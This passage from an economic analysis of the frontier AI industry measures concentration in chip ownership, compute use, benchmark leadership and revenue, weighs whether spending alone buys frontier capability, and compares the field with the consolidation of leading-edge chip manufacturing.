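The index would be 2,500 for four equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. Because the shares are squared, the largest firms account for most of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, which is 3.3 in this example.

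### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle's combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Computing power outside these five companies still more than doubled over the period, because the world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025 alone.

Google owned about a quarter of the world total, Meta a little over a tenth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together about 35%. If none of those three owned more than Google, the five companies contribute between about 1,150 and 1,500 points to the HHI for chip ownership. The other owners would add little unless one of them was very large. A market with seven to nine equal firms would have a similar HHI.

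OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud companies that own them. The ownership share is therefore a reasonable guide to who controls developers' access to computing power, but a poor guide to who trains frontier models. Meta uses much of its hardware to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and Oracle mostly rents its chips out.

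Epoch AI's estimates also have gaps. They are based largely on chip makers' reported revenue and analysts' estimates of who bought the chips, and Epoch AI can't identify the owners of a significant minority of chips. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, so they probably overstate the hyperscalers' share slightly. Outside investors own part of some data centres that Epoch AI credits to a single technology company.

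### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers used for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
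| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google had by far the most chips, yet its AI laboratory may have had fewer to work with than OpenAI, which owns almost none. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the steps behind the estimate. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were already installed and running. According to Google, about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers but also serves companies that use Gemini. Epoch AI guessed that Google DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

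Google DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Neither percentage is well established, which is why the interval is so wide.

A rented chip can count towards one company's ownership and another's use. Amazon owns a campus in Indiana with the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic is its main or only user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That deal moves computing power from one frontier developer to another without changing the ownership figures.

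The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than those for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters as much. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI may also have been wrong about Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI assumed that about half of Meta's running chips went to frontier AI and called this estimate rough.

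The five figures add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The share of the world total this represents depends on how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in use, and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were in use. The longer delay would also mean fewer chips running at Google and Meta, reducing the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the compute in use.

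The five developers' combined share was probably below half, but this is not certain. If the true figure for each were at the top of its interval, they would have had 55% of the 16 million. That is improbable, because Epoch AI would have to have underestimated all five by a wide margin.

Some of the remaining computing power trains or runs the models of smaller developers, including open-weight models on other companies' servers. Some goes to image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, so the remainder also includes computing power used by companies that compete near the frontier.

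The HHI depends heavily on whether it includes this other work. Among the five developers alone, OpenAI has 28% of the computing power and SpaceXAI 10%, and the index is about 2,220, close to the 2,000 that five equal users would give. As shares of the 16 million, the same five fleets contribute only about 325 points. The first figure describes rivalry among frontier developers, and the second reflects their share of the world's AI hardware.

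Use of computing power is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's nearly sixfold, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Their ranking may have changed since then, because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A developer's total computing power also doesn't show how much it can use to improve its models. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A developer with the same number of chips and few customers could have used nearly twice as much compute for research.

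### Who has held the top score

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of the 17, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the 17 lead changes as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

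But those 17 changes are between models, not companies. The table below uses Epoch AI's list of record-setting models to show which company led. The shares of time cover the period from the release of Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024 to the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The last column gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Models that took the lead | Share of time in the lead | Best ECI score |
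|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 15% | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 80% | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 0% | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0% | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 5% | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0% | 154.4 |
| Meta | 0 | 0% | 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0% | 153.9 |

In eight of the 17 changes, a new OpenAI model replaced an older one. The leading company changed only nine times, about once every three months. OpenAI either gained or lost the lead each time, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind never took it from each other.

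Rapid turnover at the top can happen within a closed group, because three companies could keep overtaking each other every few weeks without any outsider joining them. The turnover does show that none of the three can keep a lead for long. Part of the turnover reflects how often developers release models. If OpenAI had published half as many updates, the median lead would probably have been longer even with the same rivals.

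Other companies have come very close to the lead, though. Grok 4 scored 146.9 when it came out in July 2025, compared with 147.5 for the leading model, OpenAI's o3-pro. That difference is well within the margin of error, so Grok 4 may have been the better model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about one point behind the leader in July 2024. A slightly different choice of benchmarks could have put five companies on the list of leaders instead of three.

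The count treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks, which can reverse a close result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the earlier data, used for the seven-week figure, but is 0.8 points behind in the list used for the table. If the earlier data are right, Anthropic had not retaken the lead by June 2026.

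A looser definition of the frontier makes the group larger and less American. All eight developers in the table were within nine points of the top score, which is less than eight months of progress at the recent rate. Three of them are Chinese. Moonshot and Alibaba both scored higher than Google DeepMind, which had led as recently as December 2025.

### Who earns the revenue

Sales are much more concentrated than scores. Epoch AI's revenue estimates for September 2026 give Anthropic 56% and OpenAI 34% of the combined revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and the six leading Chinese developers. If these eight companies were the whole market, the HHI would be about 4,350, which is between the values for two equal firms (5,000) and three (about 3,330).

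The true figure for all developers is probably lower, because these estimates leave out Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and many smaller companies. Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. If it were $20 billion a year, an illustrative number, the HHI would fall to about 3,400, which is still far higher than the HHI for chip ownership.

High concentration hasn't protected the company with the most sales. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $9 billion, out of about $30 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. By August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. An HHI for just these two companies would have fallen only from 5,800 to about 5,300, because the index doesn't record which firm is largest and the new leader, like the old one, had roughly two-thirds of the sales.

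*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) studies the prices developers charge for using their models and reaches a very different conclusion about the trend.

| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| DeepSeek's share | 0% | 13% |
| Combined share of the four largest firms | about 95% | 81% |

OpenAI's falling share accounts for more than the whole decline. Its contribution to the index fell from 4,225 points (65²) in 2023, when its share was 65%, to 1,156 in 2026, when its share was 34%. The growth of other companies added about 600 points. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that this makes antitrust action less urgent.

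This estimate is hard to rely on because what the shares measure is unclear. Du had no data on how much customers bought and acknowledges using a proxy, but doesn't explain what it was. The shares can't be close to developers' shares of revenue. DeepSeek's share is more than a third of OpenAI's in Du's figures, while Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's revenue at one-fortieth of OpenAI's.

DeepSeek's 13% would be more plausible as a measure of how much people use its models, including those hosted by other companies. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If so, its $1 billion of revenue implies that customers spend roughly $12 billion a year on them. The market for using models may therefore be considerably less concentrated than the income available to train new ones. Du's figures are some evidence for that, but they don't show that frontier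 developers' revenue has become more evenly divided.

Du describes the market in 2026 as moderately concentrated because its HHI of 2,086 is below 2,500, the threshold US antitrust agencies once used for a highly concentrated market. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, so the market is still highly concentrated by the newer standard.

Even if the estimated fall in the HHI is accurate, it doesn't show that the frontier has become easier to reach. The index covers only firms that already have customers, and it falls when those customers spread their spending more evenly. It doesn't measure what a new firm would have to pay to reach the frontier. Over the three years in which Du's estimate of the index more than halved, the cost of the most expensive known training run rose more than tenfold.

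## Whether money alone buys frontier capability

A developer may need billions of dollars to reach the frontier, and may spend them without getting there. The need for money is hard to dispute, since only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on the ECI since March 2023, and all three could draw on billions. The best evidence on whether money is enough comes from companies that had plenty of it and still fell behind.

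In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026), Steve Newman counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now requires. He judged that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were having little success despite the spending. Meta had suffered from dysfunction and leadership changes, and he saw no obvious reason to think it would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. xAI kept losing important staff and had more chips than it could use. Google surprised him most because it had ample money, chips, data and researchers. Yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding, and several Google DeepMind engineers had reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude.

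All three companies have released stronger models since then, so it is possible to check how well his judgement has held up.

### xAI and the Colossus data centres

xAI is the best example of how quickly money can take a new company close to the frontier. In 2024, a year after its founding, it built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its Grok models. Fortune (2026) puts the site at roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Newman, who is otherwise scathing about xAI, grants that it built Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, in record time. By July 2025 the company had spent about $500 million on the final run for Grok 4, which came within a point of the ECI leader.

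But Grok 4 needed an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI's estimate for it is about eight times its speculative figure for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, eight times the compute is worth

ln 8 / ln 6 ≈ 1.2 years

of progress in methods. xAI may therefore have been more than a year behind OpenAI in methods and made up most of the difference with chips. This is a rough estimate, because both the figure for GPT-5 and the sixfold rate are very uncertain.

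In May 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the rent at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk's Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* cites SpaceX's share prospectus, which sets the rent at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the rental "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But Capacity reports that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware attributes the move to Colossus 1's mix of different chips, which makes training inefficient. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, so the faster ones wait for the slower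 ones. Answering customers' requests is easier on mixed hardware because each request needs only a small group of chips.

xAI also had too few customers to fill the site. Fortune quotes an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, so the rent could bring in at least 15 times as much. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center* quotes a TechCrunch report that use of Grok had plummeted after scandals over its image generator. A larger budget would not have prevented those.

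Meanwhile, Grok kept improving. In early September 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1. So the rental is better evidence that xAI struggled to win customers than that it could no longer train a good model.

### Meta's recovery

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a clear failure by frontier standards. VentureBeat describes the following year as one in which Meta was absent from the frontier. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 14 on the scale the company used in August 2026. The best models at that time scored above 60.

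Meta responded by rebuilding its AI operation around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that in July 2025 Meta began offering researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to hundreds of millions of dollars each. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the company spent billions on staff and equipment for the unit.

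The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a month before Newman's verdict. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Rivals soon released better models, but Meta then narrowed the gap. The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), all on the same scale.

| Month (2026) | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
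|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 53 | Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 6 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |

A stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta at first offered only to partners, scored 62. At that point, Newman's judgement of Meta looked badly wrong.

In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index with harder tests, and 60% of the new version relies on private questions or unpublished answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on it. By late November, the stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3 scored only 37, well below the median of 44 for models in its price range.

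A point on the new scale represents a different amount of ability than a point on the old one, so a gap of four times as many points is not necessarily four times as large. The new index also tests different skills, including scientific research tasks and code good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Still, a 20-point deficit suggests that the September score made Meta look closer to the leaders than it was. Even small changes to the index could affect some models more than others. When Artificial Analysis changed how it graded answers in August, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

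Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that, for a given score on the kinds of task that post-training had targeted, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta credits the larger base model, which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. If Meta is right, money can buy some of the breadth that Muse Spark lacked. However, the evidence comes from Meta's own tests, and Muse Wonder was not among the six highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis listed two weeks later.

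Five of those six came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the sixth was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 50 points. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it had taken first place with 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic retook the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Newman had warned against counting Google out, and its brief return to first place proved him right, though it doesn't address his complaint that programmers preferred Claude.

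### Similar scores on very different budgets

On the September index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point below Grok 4.6 and the public version of Muse Spark 1.3. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, less than half the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. It has certainly spent more since, but with annualised revenue of $1.8 billion it can't come close to matching Meta's spending.

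Meta and SpaceXAI could learn from the leaders just as Z.ai could, and they had far more compute to apply what they learned. On the harder index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight ahead of the planned release of its weights, still scored 46, nine points above Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Moonshot's model was seven weeks newer, too short a time to explain much of that difference.

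Start-ups founded by well-known researchers had a different mix of advantages. Neuron Makers' *The Talent War*, an anonymous account that should be treated with some caution, says that investors valued Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion in 2025, before either had a product. Both founders had been senior figures at OpenAI. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. The model is meant to do well for its size, so its score is a poor measure of what the company could build. A high valuation also doesn't mean that a company has that much money to spend, and neither start-up has had access to nearly as much computing power as Meta.

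Microsoft and Amazon have the computing power, and both train their own models, but neither has taken the ECI lead. It is hard to call this a failure, because Epoch AI doesn't know how much of their compute goes to training those models. They also have less reason to try, since a stake in a leading developer may be a safer investment for a cloud company than paying for another training run. Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models, and Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, according to The Tech Capital.

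### Researchers and what they know

Pay gives some idea of how scarce the best researchers are. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, around a million dollars for most researchers at frontier developers, and more than $30 million for the most sought-after.

The best-paid researchers don't have to be hundreds of times better than others to justify these differences in pay. A researcher's improvement to a model reaches every customer, so a small advantage can be worth a lot. At a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, like Anthropic, someone whose decisions raise revenue by 0.1% more than a replacement's would brings in an extra $65 million a year.

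When compute is limited, having more researchers is also a poor substitute for having better ones. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gains insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two experiments.

AI companies pay researchers partly for their knowledge of unpublished methods. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer knows the results of experiments that the new employer would have to spend heavily to repeat. Meta's hiring campaign could buy some of what its rivals had learned, which may be one reason the company recovered so quickly. That knowledge loses value as rivals develop better methods, so a company that depends on it has to keep hiring.

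Researchers also want chips to work with. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that having the most compute per researcher helps attract the best people. The article also includes a warning that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued and lead some to quit. Newman thinks success matters too, because a company that is doing well attracts money, customers and talented staff, which help it stay ahead. Meta had to pay extra partly because it couldn't offer researchers a place on a winning team.

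### Training tasks, users and time

Reinforcement learning needs practice environments for the model, such as a copy of a software project with tests that check whether the model has fixed a fault. Developers can buy some of these environments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes interviews with people at start-ups that specialise in building them. But someone still has to choose tasks that teach widely useful skills, and Meta's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks suggests that this is hard.

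User data helps less than its quantity would suggest. Google and Meta serve billions of people, but that didn't keep either in front. Records of programmers correcting a coding agent are probably more useful for training than searches or social media posts, and a developer gets those records only if programmers use its product. Cursor, which makes a popular coding agent, had this kind of data but said a shortage of compute had held back its training, so it arranged to use the Colossus infrastructure.

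Turning money into computing power also takes time. A gigawatt data centre takes a year or two to build, and the chips also have to be installed. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware running, though it later cut this to weeks. Anthropic signed deals for several gigawatts with Amazon and Google in April 2026, but the capacity will arrive over several years. By contrast, Colossus 1 was available in less than a month, according to ActuIA.

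Anthropic probably paid a premium to get computing power quickly. If the full $15 billion a year were for Colossus 1, which has 300,000 H100-equivalents, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3 Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run. The real price is lower than $5.70 because the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks the premium may still be large. Anthropic could pay to avoid the delay only because a competitor had already built a data centre it didn't need.

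### What five companies can show

Money does not guarantee a place at the frontier, since Meta was well funded and still fell far behind in the year after Llama 4. It is much harder to say how far money improves a company's chances. By Newman's count, two of the five big spenders succeeded. If those five were a random sample, that result would fit any underlying success rate from about 5% to 85%. If Google also counted as a success, the range would be about 15% to 95%.

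OpenAI and Anthropic raised so much partly because their models were already good, so comparing budgets with results overstates the effect of money. Some failures bias the comparison the other way, because the companies might have achieved more with the same budgets if they had made better decisions. Newman blamed Meta's failure on poor management and changes of leadership, and the scandals over Grok's images drove users away.

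The answer also depends on when one looks. Meta's larger model arrived 14 months after the company began its overhaul, and Google went from trailing its rivals in May to briefly holding first place in October. A rich company can survive a failed model and pay for another attempt. Inflection AI and Adept had little chance to try again before larger companies hired away their founders.

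## The consolidation of leading-edge chip manufacturing as a precedent

Chipmakers faced rising fixed costs long before AI developers did. In the early 2000s, 25 companies could make the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Three can do so now, and one of them makes most of these chips. Their history shows how rising costs can reduce the number of companies at the leading edge, although a chip factory differs from a trained model in ways that limit the comparison.

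### From 25 manufacturers to three

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm). The number once matched the size of features on the chip, but it is now mostly a label. A new generation traditionally made features about 30% smaller, which halved the area of a circuit, so twice as many circuits fitted on a chip.

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts the companies with a leading-edge factory up to 2016. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* provides the 2023 count.

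| Period | Generation | Companies making it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 130 nm | 25 |
| 2014–2016 | 14 to 16 nm | 4 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries) |
| 2023 | Below 10 nm | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |
| 2026 | 2 nm or similar | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |

The three are far from equal. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. According to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), TSMC had 64.4% of the world's foundry revenue in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% and Samsung second, with 5.9%. These shares give an HHI of about 5,350, higher than the 5,000 for two equal firms.

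The foundry figures include older types of chip and exclude the processors Intel makes for itself. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts TSMC's 2024 share of advanced chip manufacturing alone at 90%. AI developers depend heavily on that one supplier. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is his company's output, not electricity.

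### Why most manufacturers left

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Thompson and Spanuth found a slower increase for leading-edge factories of 11% a year over 25 years, doubling the cost every six or seven years. The cost reached about $7 billion in 2017. At the same growth rate, it would be $18 billion in 2026, within the range of $10 billion to $20 billion that ICLE, a law and economics research centre, gives for advanced factories.

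Developing a new manufacturing process costs roughly as much as building the factory, according to an earlier working paper by Thompson and Spanuth (2018). A company needs many orders to recover that money. Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, each holding dozens of chips or more. If a factory and its process together cost $14 billion and produce two million wafers before they become outdated, they add $7,000 to the cost of each wafer. If they produce only half a million, they add $28,000.

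When Thompson and Spanuth included process development, fixed costs rose 13% a year, while the semiconductor market grew only 5% a year. That difference explains part of the fall from 25 manufacturers to four over 14 years. If each manufacturer needs revenue in proportion to its fixed costs, those growth rates would cut the number of viable companies by a factor of 2.8, to nine. In the entry model described earlier, which takes the square root of that factor, 15 would survive.

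The leading edge may have grown more slowly than the overall market, which would explain some of the difference. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) points to technical difficulty and economies of scale as well as cost.

Foundries also made it easy for chip companies to stop investing in factories while still selling advanced chips of their own design. Most chip companies still ran their own factories when TSMC began making chips for others in 1987, according to Silicon Valley Microelectronics' *Foundry Wars Begin*. When a company switched to a foundry, its orders helped the foundry pay for the next generation of manufacturing technology. Foundries also made chip design much easier to enter, since a company such as Nvidia never had to build a factory.

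Manufacturers also learn by producing. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that producing one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37% work. If each step ruins one in 10,000, 90% work, and a working chip costs less than half as much to make. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* describes much of the necessary knowledge as tacit, meaning that engineers gain it through years of experience. A newcomer with few orders gives its engineers little chance to gain that experience.

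GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge in August 2018, when it ended work on its 7-nanometre process. AMD, which had once owned GlobalFoundries' factories, already relied on TSMC for many of its most advanced processors. Paolo Gargini, who had led the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that GlobalFoundries had been doing nothing special and that two suppliers were enough.

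GlobalFoundries stayed in business after leaving the frontier. Its revenue from less advanced chips was $6.8 billion in 2025, although TSMC's revenue was 18 times as much. TSMC could also charge more for its work. According to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*, TSMC's revenue per wafer was 13% higher in 2019 than in 2014, while GlobalFoundries' fell by 2% and that of UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, fell by 14%.

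### How Intel lost the lead

In the mid-2010s, Intel still dominated leading-edge chip manufacturing, having spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a decade. Then its 10-nanometre process ran years late, and TSMC overtook it with a comparable process in 2018.

Rising costs had removed most of Intel's competitors by then, but they didn't protect it from the few that remained. Intel's factories mainly made Intel's own designs, so their volume depended on how well those sold. TSMC served many designers, including Apple, so it could benefit from the growth of smartphones and later of AI without designing a successful chip itself. Mistakes are also hard to reverse in this industry. ICLE notes that a manufacturer that falls one generation behind can lose customers for years.

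AI developers have changed places much more often, and Intel's experience suggests that such changes can continue even after most competitors have gone.

### Governments that paid to get back in

Japan is trying to create a new leading-edge manufacturer, Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 and plans to start at 2 nanometres with technology from IBM. Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) reports that government support should exceed ¥3 trillion ($18.8 billion) by the end of fiscal 2027. Private companies had committed ¥167.6 billion, less than 6% of that amount.

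Even that may not be enough. Rapidus needs to invest ¥4 trillion, or roughly $25 billion, to reach about 25,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* (2026). An industry analyst quoted in UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) said TSMC was due to invest $62 billion in 2026 alone.

Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and had working 2-nanometre transistors by July. A year later, it still had no committed volume customer, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). On 11 November, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. Ten days later, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*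 (Shilov, 2026) cast doubt on that date. SRAM is the fast memory built into processors, and a company that can't make it reliably isn't ready to make complete processors.

China's SMIC has made more progress. By about 2022 it was making 7-nanometre chips, roughly four years after TSMC, even though export controls kept it from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into the industry, and IAPS notes that some of that money was lost to corruption and waste.

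SMIC's revenue rose 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026, bringing its share of the foundry market to 5.4%, close behind Samsung's. But UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) reports that China's three largest foundries together held 8.5% of the market, down from about 9.7% in 2022. Demand for AI chips had mostly benefited TSMC. Market share is an incomplete test of China's policy, though, because the government values a domestic source of advanced chips even if it is expensive and behind the frontier.

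The United States has mostly supported companies that were already at the frontier. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, it awarded subsidies to Intel, TSMC and Samsung for factories in the country. Such subsidies can change where chips are made without adding another manufacturer. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The company now makes processors with its 18A technology, which is meant to compete with 2-nanometre chips.

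Subsidies don't guarantee customers. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, warned that subsidised American factories making older chips would struggle if buyers kept choosing the cheapest supplier. Rapidus has a similar problem at the leading edge because buyers would have to trust an unproven manufacturer with an expensive design. By November 2026, none of these programmes had produced a fourth company at the frontier.

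### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI also has high fixed costs and scarce experts, but almost everything happens faster.

| | Leading-edge chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the main fixed cost to double | 6 to 7 years for a factory | 6 to 7 months for a final training run, at growth of 3.5 times a year |
| Time for a new company to get near the frontier | At least 5 years for Rapidus | 17 months for xAI |
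| Lag of Chinese followers | About 4 years for SMIC at 7 nm | 7 months on average |
| What an outsider can learn from the product | Some of the chip's structure | How the model behaves, and its weights if the developer releases them |
| Use of equipment that someone else owns | Can order chips but not run its own process | Can rent a cluster and train its own model |

If AI revenue stopped keeping up with costs, companies could drop out much faster than chipmakers did. The chip market took 14 years to shrink by a factor of 2.8 relative to its fixed costs. If customer spending on AI doubled each year while the cost of staying at the frontier grew 3.5-fold, the same change would take less than two years. Both figures look too pessimistic so far, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that and OpenAI's research compute budget has risen more slowly.

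An AI model also loses its value sooner than a chip factory. TSMC's 5-nanometre lines were still full in 2026, six years after they entered production, whereas an open-weight model usually matches a closed model within months.

Expertise is scarce in both chipmaking and AI, but it moves more easily between AI companies. A few researchers can take a training method to a new employer and test it on rented chips. IBM reportedly has about ten engineers at the Rapidus site to help transfer its technology, but Rapidus still has to learn to run every step on its own machines.

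Copying helps AI followers even more. Published weights are a working model, whereas a stolen chip process is of little use without a factory. Distillation has no close counterpart in chipmaking, because taking a chip apart reveals little about how to make millions of them without defects.

Renting makes it less risky to try to reach the frontier in AI. OpenAI reached it on rented chips, and xAI could rent out a data centre it didn't need. A factory that fails to make advanced chips may be able to switch to older ones, but it has far fewer other uses than a data centre.

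Followers in AI also gain more from waiting than followers in chipmaking do. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) reports that the cost per transistor, which had fallen steadily for decades, began to level off around 2012. Even by the slower estimates, the cost of matching a given AI capability falls threefold a year. The two measures aren't equivalent, since the cost per transistor isn't what a manufacturer pays to acquire an older process. But SMIC's four-year lag is consistent with slow catching up, though export controls account for some of it.

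Most of these differences make it easier to follow than to lead, so the chip precedent is a better guide to how many companies can lead in AI than to how far behind the others will be. It would be more useful for predicting that gap if the leading AI developers kept their best models to themselves and others stopped releasing weights.

Extending past trends can be misleading even about the number of leaders. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if trends continued, the leading edge would support only one manufacturer at some point between 2026 and 2032. They didn't expect this to happen and used the result to argue that the trends couldn't continue.

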